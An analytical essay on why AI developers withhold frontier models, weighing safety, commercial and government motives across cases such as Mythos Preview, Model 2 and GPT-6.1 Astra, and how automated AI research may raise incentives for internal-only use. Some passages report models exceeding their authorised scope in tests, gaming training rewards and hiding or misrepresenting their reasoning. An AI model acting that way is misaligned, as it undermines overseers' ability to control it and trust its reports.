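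That is probably true of the vetted users. Those left out lose access if the developer would otherwise have released the model to everyone. If it would have kept the model internal, they lose nothing directly, but they now have to compete with companies that can use it. A small security firm could reasonably prefer nobody having Mythos to only its largest competitors having it.

In April, OpenAI was admitting thousands of individuals, while Anthropic was working with about 50 organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber may have been less dangerous than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic was too strict. By October, Anthropic was also accepting individuals, with identity checks and the aim of deciding within two days.

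## Can safety reasons for withholding be told apart from commercial ones?

Rules that keep hackers away from a model can also save chips and hinder competitors, so one restriction may serve several purposes. One way to separate these purposes is to consider how a developer with only one of them would act. A developer worried about danger would restrict a model when tests show it is dangerous, and widen access once safeguards work. A developer short of chips would widen access when more chips arrive. If a government is behind the restriction, changes in access should coincide with the government's decisions.

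| | If safety drives it | If commerce drives it | If a government drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the restriction starts | After tests or incidents show a danger | When chips are short, or when selling would help rivals | After an order, or when new rules are coming |
| What ends it | Safeguards that pass tests | More chips, cheaper serving, or a rival's equally good model | A licence, an approval or a change in the rules |
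| Whom the developer refuses | Dangerous uses, and people it can't check | Competitors, and customers who pay little | People in particular countries |
| What it costs the developer | Sales that would have been profitable | Little, after counting what it gains elsewhere | Sales, usually against its wishes |
| Staff use of the model | Restricted too, if the danger comes from the model itself | Continues or grows | Depends on the order |

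The last row depends on the kind of danger. A developer that fears criminals will use its model to break into computers can withhold it from customers and still let its own staff use it, because it knows who they are. But if it fears that the model will disobey instructions, most of the danger remains even when customers have no access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is less likely to come from customers' use than from the company's own. Heavy internal use is therefore evidence that fear of misalignment is not the reason for withholding a model, though fear of hackers still could be.

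Lost revenue is also hard to interpret, because a company that withholds a model to free chips for research gives up sales too. The loss supports the safety explanation only if the company gained nothing comparable in return.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release the full version because of concerns about malicious uses such as fake news. It published a much smaller version and samples of the full model's writing. Anima Anandkumar, then Nvidia's director of machine learning research, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear and of making the work hard to reproduce.

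OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two researchers had already published a copy they had trained themselves. OpenAI lifted the restriction without adding a safeguard, which doesn't fit the table very well. But a cautious developer could reasonably have stopped worrying when the harm it feared didn't appear.

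Limited chips and pricing are poor explanations for withholding GPT-2, because the model was small enough for outsiders to run themselves and OpenAI had no product to protect. The charge that OpenAI wanted publicity is harder to dismiss, because it set up a company to attract investors a month after the announcement, and the attention probably helped. Still, most of the attention came in the first few weeks, so OpenAI didn't need to hold the model back for almost nine months to get it.

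### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it published test results in the system card. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company expected others to release similar models in 6 to 18 months.

In the leaked draft announcement, which Fortune reported on in March, Anthropic gave this safety reason and also a commercial one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The draft is better evidence of a cost motive than anything critics have produced, because Anthropic wrote it before the public argument about its motives began.

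The Economist had suggested a chip shortage and the value of publicity as reasons for restricting Mythos. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff in a memo that Anthropic had built its strategy on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI, and that it had failed to buy enough compute. CNBC reviewed the memo, and the newsletter Universe of AI passed on its contents. This is a competitor's view, and in the passages the newsletter carried, the officer doesn't claim that Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the shortage.

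Later events fit both explanations. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic credited progress on safeguards when it announced its plans for general release, but Fable 5's price per token was also 60% below Mythos Preview's. If Anthropic's costs had fallen by nearly as much, the safeguards and the lower costs arrived at about the same time, and we can't tell from the release date which one Anthropic had been waiting for.

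The restrictions that remained after June are more informative. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic blocks Fable's answers only in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Safety explains these restrictions better, although they benefit Anthropic's own security product.

Rivalry looks like a weaker explanation. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale two months after announcing Mythos Preview, well before the earliest date it had expected others to catch up. If it had mainly been protecting a lead, it would probably have waited longer.

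### Model 2

Anthropic described Model 2 as an exploratory version that it had never intended to release, which is neither a safety reason nor quite a commercial one. Some coverage nevertheless attributed the decision to safety concerns. *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, claims that Anthropic considered the model too powerful to release.

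Xataka's own details count against that claim. It reports that Anthropic found Model 2 no worse aligned than Mythos 5 when it approved the model for internal use, and that the company didn't run its full set of tests because it had no plans to release the model. If fear of misuse had driven the decision, Anthropic should have measured the danger before deciding, but it seems to have made the decision first.

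Fear that Model 2 would misbehave is no more convincing as a reason for withholding it, since staff used it heavily for agentic work. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the same report, but Axios says the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

Neither of the two commercial arguments is strong. Mowshowitz notes that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5, which he thinks is a reason to hold Model 2 back. Low adoption would reduce the revenue Anthropic could expect from a slightly better model. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic carried on internally while others slowed down, it would most likely be the first to reach AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. But Anthropic could have used Model 2 internally while also selling it. The company's own explanation fits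 the known facts at least as well as either argument.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Meta's Muse

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer accepting a commercial cost, because the company needed revenue growth to attract investors. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI acknowledged the delay on 18 November and said it had needed more time to bring the model up to its internal safety standards.

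OpenAI also paused the training of some systems and introduced Control Room, which lets it track the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop any that look dangerous. It had already restricted its own researchers' work on GPT-6 Astra in August. A developer that only wanted to keep its best model for itself would have had little reason to take these steps.

A commercial explanation is still possible, since OpenAI may have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to earn less once the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale. A lack of chips is unlikely to have been the main reason for withholding it if it was about the same size as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI kept selling.

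GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, the day before OpenAI's statement. If it passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, the delay ended as a safety delay should. If OpenAI relaxed the tests because it needed the revenue, it ended a safety delay for commercial reasons. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing both models' results on the same tests.

Meta's reasons are even less clear. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He was also suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and the delay was a convenient example of a company being careful without one. Meta has also postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, probably just because the model was disappointing. An outsider would need the original launch date and the results that led Meta to change it to tell the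 two kinds of delay apart.

### When governments decide

A government can take a model off the market against its developer's wishes. The US government did this to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using export controls after their launch in June. Anthropic had just finished the safeguards and started selling the models, so neither its own safety concerns nor its commercial interests explain the suspension. A chip shortage doesn't explain it either, because a shortage would give Anthropic no reason to select customers by nationality, as it did when it restored Mythos 5 to American organisations.

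Investors and executives told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that they wanted the government to make these decisions by set rules instead of case by case. One of them, Mark Pincus, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that developers might game any benchmark that decided whether they could release a model. Gaming the benchmark would also make motives harder to identify, because a low danger score could mean either that the model was safe or that its developer had learned how to get low scores.

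Developers have held some products back in Europe while releasing them elsewhere, which allows a cleaner comparison. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but didn't offer it in the European Union until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had complained that it had too little information. In 2024 Meta said it would release a Llama model that could handle images everywhere except the EU, citing the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The model posed the same dangers in the EU as elsewhere, and Meta didn't need chips to serve it because users would run it themselves. Regulation is therefore the likely reason, though Meta was also lobbying against the rules and had an interest in making them look burdensome.

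State pressure is harder to detect when a developer acts before it receives an order. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing and to persuade governments that their models were acceptably safe. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities could have reduced a real danger, made government action less likely and reassured future shareholders.

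There are also objections to leaving the choice with developers. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls deciding who gets frontier models a new form of power, and describes it as uncomfortable that a private company has so much of it. It also says that a government forcing a company to sell to its competitors has drawbacks.

### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios on the idea of keeping future frontier models for internal use only, which goes well beyond delaying one model. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

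The sources worry mostly about control. Models are getting better at gaming the tests that reward them in training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning. They can do this with staff as well as with customers. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents. Keeping models internal would stop customers from misusing them, but it does little about the control problems that worry these employees most.

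Anthropic made a similar point when it told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It added that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models, and that it may hold back even to its own disadvantage. As an example, it said it had delayed a recent model's pretraining to improve security. Such a delay is useful evidence because it holds up the company's own research as well as its sales. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said how long the delay lasted.

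Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profit over safety and release a dangerous model for the revenue. Some critics of the Mythos restrictions suspected instead that a company was withholding a model for commercial benefit and calling it safety. Both suspicions can be reasonable, because whether release or withholding is more profitable depends on the supply of chips and the strength of competitors. The motive for using a model only internally would be especially hard to determine, since the policy could appeal both to staff who fear misuse and to executives who want the chips for research.

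Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the employees' current fears a distraction, though he would want the labs closed if their models proved unsafe. Nvidia sells the chips used to train these models, so he has an obvious interest in the training continuing.

Cost may also explain some of the difference between what insiders and customers see. Parekh (2026) estimates in the newsletter post *AI* that a 36-hour research run uses about 31 million tokens, worth about $1,250 at the highest list prices. A subscriber using a $200 monthly plan to its limit gets about 3 million tokens in the same time, so the run would take more than two weeks. Most subscribers therefore couldn't reproduce what researchers do with a model, even after its general release.

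### Why a developer's word can't settle it

A developer will usually give a safety reason if it has one, but it may also do so when the main reason is commercial, because safety sounds better than a shortage of chips. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking the two motives equally likely. If a developer with a safety motive would cite safety 95% of the time, and one with a commercial motive would do so 80% of the time, then hearing the claim raises the probability of a safety motive only to

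$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.80} \approx 54\%.$$

Suppose the developer gets plenty of new chips but keeps the restriction. If that would happen 90% of the time with a safety motive and 30% of the time with a commercial one, the probability of a safety motive rises from 50% to 75%. These percentages are invented, but what a developer does when its circumstances change should generally be stronger evidence of its motive than the explanation it gives.

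Often there is no single motive. Suppose selling a model would bring in 30 after serving costs but cost the developer 12 in lost research, and that the developer values the expected harm from misuse at 22. Neither cost alone would stop the release, but together they come to 34, so the developer withholds the model. Its safety team and its finance team could each truthfully say that the company would have released the model if not for their concern. This could easily describe Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic had reason to worry about both hackers and serving costs.

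If each cost were 40 instead, either alone would stop the release. An outsider who saw the restriction stay after the chip shortage ended might wrongly conclude that chips had never mattered.

### Records that could settle it

The most useful evidence would be dated records made before anyone had to defend the decision. If the company removed a launch from its calendar before the safety tests began, the tests can't have been the reason. If it set a launch date, reserved chips for the launch and then cancelled after the model failed a safety test, the safety explanation would be hard to dispute.

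Once Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model falls within the scope of its safety policy, the policy gives it 30 days to publish a discussion of the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, argues that the company missed this deadline. Staff had an early version of Mythos 42 days before Anthropic published the system card. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, so whether it was late depends on that date.

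Compute plans would show how many chips the developer had set aside for serving the model, and what it used them for after cancelling the release. If the chips went straight to research, and the safety tests were no worse than for earlier models, a commercial motive would be the natural explanation. OpenAI has published figures on how its chip use changed after it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, so companies can disclose some of this information when they want to.

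Records of internal use should cover who could use the model, for which tasks, and whether anyone checked, because a written limit isn't enough. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission that its after-the-fact monitoring doesn't cover all employees, or all use of its most sensitive computing clusters. He also describes a mistake, lasting almost a year, in which about 50,000 people working through an outside vendor had 133 million exchanges without the usual biology safeguards because the traffic carried an "internal use" label.

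The developer would also have to commit to a safety threshold before seeing the results. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it. That may be sensible, but it means outsiders can't infer the reason for a decision from the written rule. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that the largest developers agree in advance on a capability level beyond which further progress would require extra safety guarantees. Inc. Russia notes that no such binding agreement exists.

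Companies won't publish all of this, since release calendars and chip plans would help their competitors. An outside reviewer could read the records in confidence and report only whether they support the stated reason. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. It didn't request one for the report that disclosed Model 2.

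## Will the incentive to withhold grow as AI automates AI research?

On commercial grounds, a developer should sell a model when the profit outweighs two losses: the research it can't do because customers are using its chips, and the harm from helping rivals do research. If AI does more of AI research, both losses should grow. Whether developers then sell less depends on whether customers also pay more.

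### The argument for more withholding

As models take over more of the research, each chip that runs them becomes more useful to the developer. A chip running a model that can only write routine code saves researchers some typing, but if the model can also choose, run and interpret experiments, the same chip does work that would otherwise require another researcher.

This means developers give up more valuable research when they use chips to serve customers. In the earlier example, a developer with 150 chip-hours spent 80 on research, 40 on selling its mid-sized model and 30 on selling its largest. If automation doubles the value of each chip-hour of research and prices stay the same, the developer should spend 100 on research and only 10 on selling the largest model. If it had just 100 chip-hours, it should use 10 instead of 40 to sell the mid-sized model.

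Faster research also increases what a developer gains from a delay. By Amdahl's law, if AI does half of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

times faster. If AI does nine-tenths of the work ten times faster, the whole goes 5.3 times faster. The table shows how much progress a three-month release lag then holds back from customers.

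| Share of the work AI does ten times faster | Speed of research | Progress in three months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3 months |
| Half | 1.8 | 5.5 months |
| Three-quarters | 3.1 | 9 months |
| Nine-tenths | 5.3 | 16 months |

If AI research runs at roughly triple speed, a developer that releases every model after three months is ahead of its customers by nine months of progress at the old pace. The last stretch of automation speeds up research the most. Raising the automated share of the work from 50% to 60% makes research about 20% faster, but raising it from 80% to 90% makes research 47% faster. A rival would therefore gain much more from buying a slightly better model when most of the work is already automated than it would early on.

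The argument assumes that research gains value faster than sales do. A model that can do most of an AI researcher's job can probably do much of an engineer's or a lawyer's job too, and customers would pay more for it. If the value of a chip-hour doubled for customers as well as for research, the developer in the example would divide its chips as before.

But customers may not benefit as much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow abilities could improve first because software can easily check whether a program runs faster, but not whether legal advice is sound. A model that was much better at research but only slightly better at everything else would raise both costs of selling without bringing in much more revenue. Model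 2 may be an early example, if Mowshowitz is right that it is mainly an in-house tool.

Faster progress also makes holding a model back more expensive. If every developer triples its pace, a model that would have led the market for seven weeks leads for a little over two, and a three-month delay makes it badly out of date. Models less than six months old already bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A delay of the same length would protect more research but lose more sales, so developers might shorten it, or skip a release and sell the next model instead.

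### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. One question was whether organisations would release AI that could significantly accelerate AI research or keep it internal.

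Twenty people gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend, for example on the company or on what governments did. The table shows how many interviews included each reason.

| Reasons to expect internal use | Interviews | Reasons to expect public release | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling would help competitors | 12 | Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
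| Compute is limited | 10 | Governments would intervene | 7 |
| Abilities would spread through copying or to irresponsible users | 6 | Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | 6 |
| | | Customers can find uses that developers can't | 4 |
| | | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

Twelve interviewees mentioned competitors, but only ten expected internal use, so at least two raised the point without clearly predicting that companies would act on it.

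A former frontier-company researcher thought companies would get more from using models that can automate AI research than from selling them, because "$100,000 in compute resources might be worth $1,000,000" in researchers' salaries. That return would beat the roughly $4.50 that Anthropic had left for each dollar it spent serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, but the researcher's figures were an illustration, not a measurement. In reply to the secrecy argument, a start-up founder said that "holding a model back is expensive", since developers have to raise enormous sums every year and show investors growing revenue.

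The study's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting AI with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. Field and colleagues don't explain how this fits with ten out of 20. The abstract's wording is broader, because someone can expect the best models to become less available without expecting companies to keep every research-capable model internal. But the ten and the six with mixed views add up to only 16, so the 17 must come from a different way of classifying the interviews. Ten out of 20 is the safer figure because Field and colleagues describe how they sorted those answers.

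Neither number is strong evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and recruited ten of the final 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. People who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to accept. One author identified the reasons alone, without testing whether a second person would agree, and Claude sorted the answers into categories.

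The question also covered too wide a range of models. The interviewers described research-capable AI as systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra meet that standard, and both went on general sale, so the forecast of internal use was wrong about the first such models. But many interviewees were presumably imagining something closer to an autonomous researcher, and their forecast about that could still be right.

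### What the developers expect

Anthropic said in an updated prospectus that it might soon cross a threshold in its own safety policy. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* describes that threshold as progress at about twice the pace Anthropic would expect without a large contribution from AI. METR's figures imply an uplift of about 1.7 times in October 2026, which is close to the threshold. Anthropic also thought widespread automation of research could come as early as 2027.

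According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic hadn't found that any current model crossed the self-improvement threshold, but it admitted that it hadn't always noticed a significant acceleration immediately. A company that can't promptly tell how much its models speed up research also can't estimate well what exclusive use of them is worth.

Besides the plan to have AI improve AI, the prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which is based on a draft that Reuters saw. The company evidently means to both use its models for research and sell them, and the prospectus doesn't announce a move to internal-only models.

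Pachocki, at OpenAI, thinks a burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, similar to the company's sudden run of results in mathematics. He says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. He is well placed to know that, but his forecast is more speculative, because ideas about pretraining have to be tested with experiments, whereas a mathematical idea needs only a proof.

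If a new model produced most of its useful research ideas in an early burst, its developer would have more reason to delay the release than to cancel it. Suppose the model can find 20 good ideas for the next training run in its first two months, and hardly any after that. A developer that waits two months before selling the model would have all 20 ideas before a rival could start looking. A rival that then buys the model could find many of the same ideas, but it would be two months behind. The developer would gain little by withholding the model for another year.

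The best-known forecast of internal use is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. As Field and colleagues summarise it, AI begins 2027 doing research under human direction and ends up improving itself faster than people can follow. The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, keeps its strongest model internal in January to concentrate on research. In July, after competitors release their own models, it sells a smaller, cheaper version of a later model. The scenario's combination of research use, a company distilling its own models, and competition is plausible, but Kokotajlo and colleagues invented these decisions, so they aren't evidence of what companies will do.

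### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A head start is worth far more if it compounds. A better model speeds up research, research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces a better model. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, asked when this loop would keep accelerating progress without any additional staff or chips. Their condition is

$$a \times b \times c > 1.$$

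Here $a$ is the return to research, or how fast training efficiency grows compared with research effort. $b$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's capability index, and $c$ is how many points a model gains when training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. They estimate that $a$ is 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. They estimate that $c$ is 6.5. One more point would then have to increase research effort by at least 15%.

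The economists estimate that it has recently been adding about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive by the end of that period, the gain per point would be

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%.$$

They think the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff survey about Mythos Preview is very likely too high. The estimate based on METR's results was closer to 2%, although it used Anthropic's index instead of Epoch's.

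The effect of each point may have grown recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the first 12 of those 16 points raised productivity by only 5% each, the last four must have raised it by about 22% each, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

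The incentive to withhold can grow even if the loop never sustains itself. With 9% per point, the loop's strength is a little under 0.6. Each gain then leads to another roughly 60% as large, which leads to another roughly 60% as large as that, and so on, for a total of more than twice the original gain. A developer would already have some reason to protect such a gain. If the strength rose above 1 and stayed there, the total would have no limit, and a lead of a few weeks could grow until rivals could no longer close it.

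The gains from automating AI research could slow. If an important calculation already runs at half the chips' maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress depends on improving something else. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more friction and repetition as developers add agents and compute, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow research, but it strengthens one of the reasons to withhold. Suppose a company's researchers have 10 good ideas a week and enough chips to test 12. If a new model raises the number of ideas to 100, the company can still test only 12, so its research speeds up by 20%. Extra chips, which would have added nothing before, now let the company test more ideas. It therefore has more reason to take chips away from customers, even though the model has helped less than expected.

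### Why developers might keep selling

The model in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) includes an economic loop in which higher output finances further research. A single company has a similar loop, because its sales pay for research. If Anthropic spent the $4.50 left from each dollar spent on serving on chips a year later, one chip-hour sold today would buy about 4.5 chip-hours of research next year. Using that hour for research now makes sense only if research is worth more than 4.5 times as much today as it will be next year. An additional sale probably earns less than the average, which lowers this threshold, but giving up all sales would still mean doing much less research later.

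Withholding a model also achieves little while competitors sell models that are nearly as good. This would change if exclusive use let one company pull further ahead, because the next-best model would then be a poorer substitute. A developer's incentive to withhold could therefore become strong soon after it gains a clear lead.

Automation can't remove gains from trade as easily. Models may learn some of their customers' expertise, but that won't automatically give developers a hospital's patients or a bank's licence. The newsletter writer technologik similarly argues in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers have strong incentives to get their systems permitted, adopted and integrated across the economy, and that faster model development doesn't remove the obstacles.

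Leaks shorten any advantage. Employees change jobs, spies steal information, and other researchers discover the same things independently. If a new method takes three months to reach competitors, keeping the model secret can't protect the method for much longer than that. If AI triples the pace of research, however, those three months contain nine months of progress at the old pace, so leaks would have to speed up too to limit the advantage as much as they do now.

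Governments might not let a company keep such a powerful model to itself. One frontier-company researcher predicted an FBI raid, while others expected testing, reporting and mandatory access for government agencies. None of this guarantees general release. The interviewees mostly used "internal" to mean withheld from the public and customers, so a model could be shared with a government and still count as internal.

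Public opposition could make chips scarcer as well. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Fewer data centres would slow the feedback loop but also make each existing chip more valuable, and a developer might respond by serving fewer customers.

### What would agreed limits on pace do?

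An agreed limit would reduce the value of exclusive use if it stopped developers from training stronger models. Suppose the leading developer reaches the limit three months before its nearest rival, and the limit stays in place for a year after the leader reaches it. For the last nine months, both have equally good models, and neither can use its model to train a better one. Neither has a lead to protect, so both have a strong commercial reason to sell their models if they are safe enough. They could also serve customers with the chips they would have used to train the next model.

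Pachocki's proposed limit is of this kind and would last until developers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had backed a pause on the condition that several well-resourced developers in several countries stop on the same terms. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* adds that Anthropic's later call for a slower pace concerned models that could fully automate AI research, not the ones it was selling. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but won't slow down alone.

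The effect depends on what the limit covers. If developers may still research algorithms, they can collect ideas and test them on small models until the limit ends, and the leader will still want to keep its best research tool from rivals. A limit on sales alone would widen the capability gap, because companies could keep improving models that customers couldn't buy. A developer that secretly broke the limit would also gain an unusually large advantage, because its competitors would have stopped. Outsiders would therefore need to check internal models and training runs as well as products.

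### Signs of a growing incentive

Model 2 is one unreleased model at one company. The evidence would be much stronger if two or three developers each kept several successive models internal after the models had passed safety tests and while chips were available to serve them. One forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that a lot of internal-only use of very advanced systems would indicate a fast acceleration.

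Compute figures could show the change earlier. Paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute fell between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but the amount spent on serving them more than doubled. If that amount fell while customers were still waiting and prices were rising, the company would clearly be valuing additional compute more for research than for serving customers. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is weaker evidence, because internal coding models may have started with a tiny share and the chips could have come from other research.

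Restrictions on what customers may do with a model would be more specific evidence of rivalry than a delayed release. Anthropic already limits Fable 5's help with research on language models. If other developers did the same while still selling their models for law, medicine and ordinary programming, they would probably be protecting their research lead, because a chip shortage would give them no reason to restrict AI research in particular.
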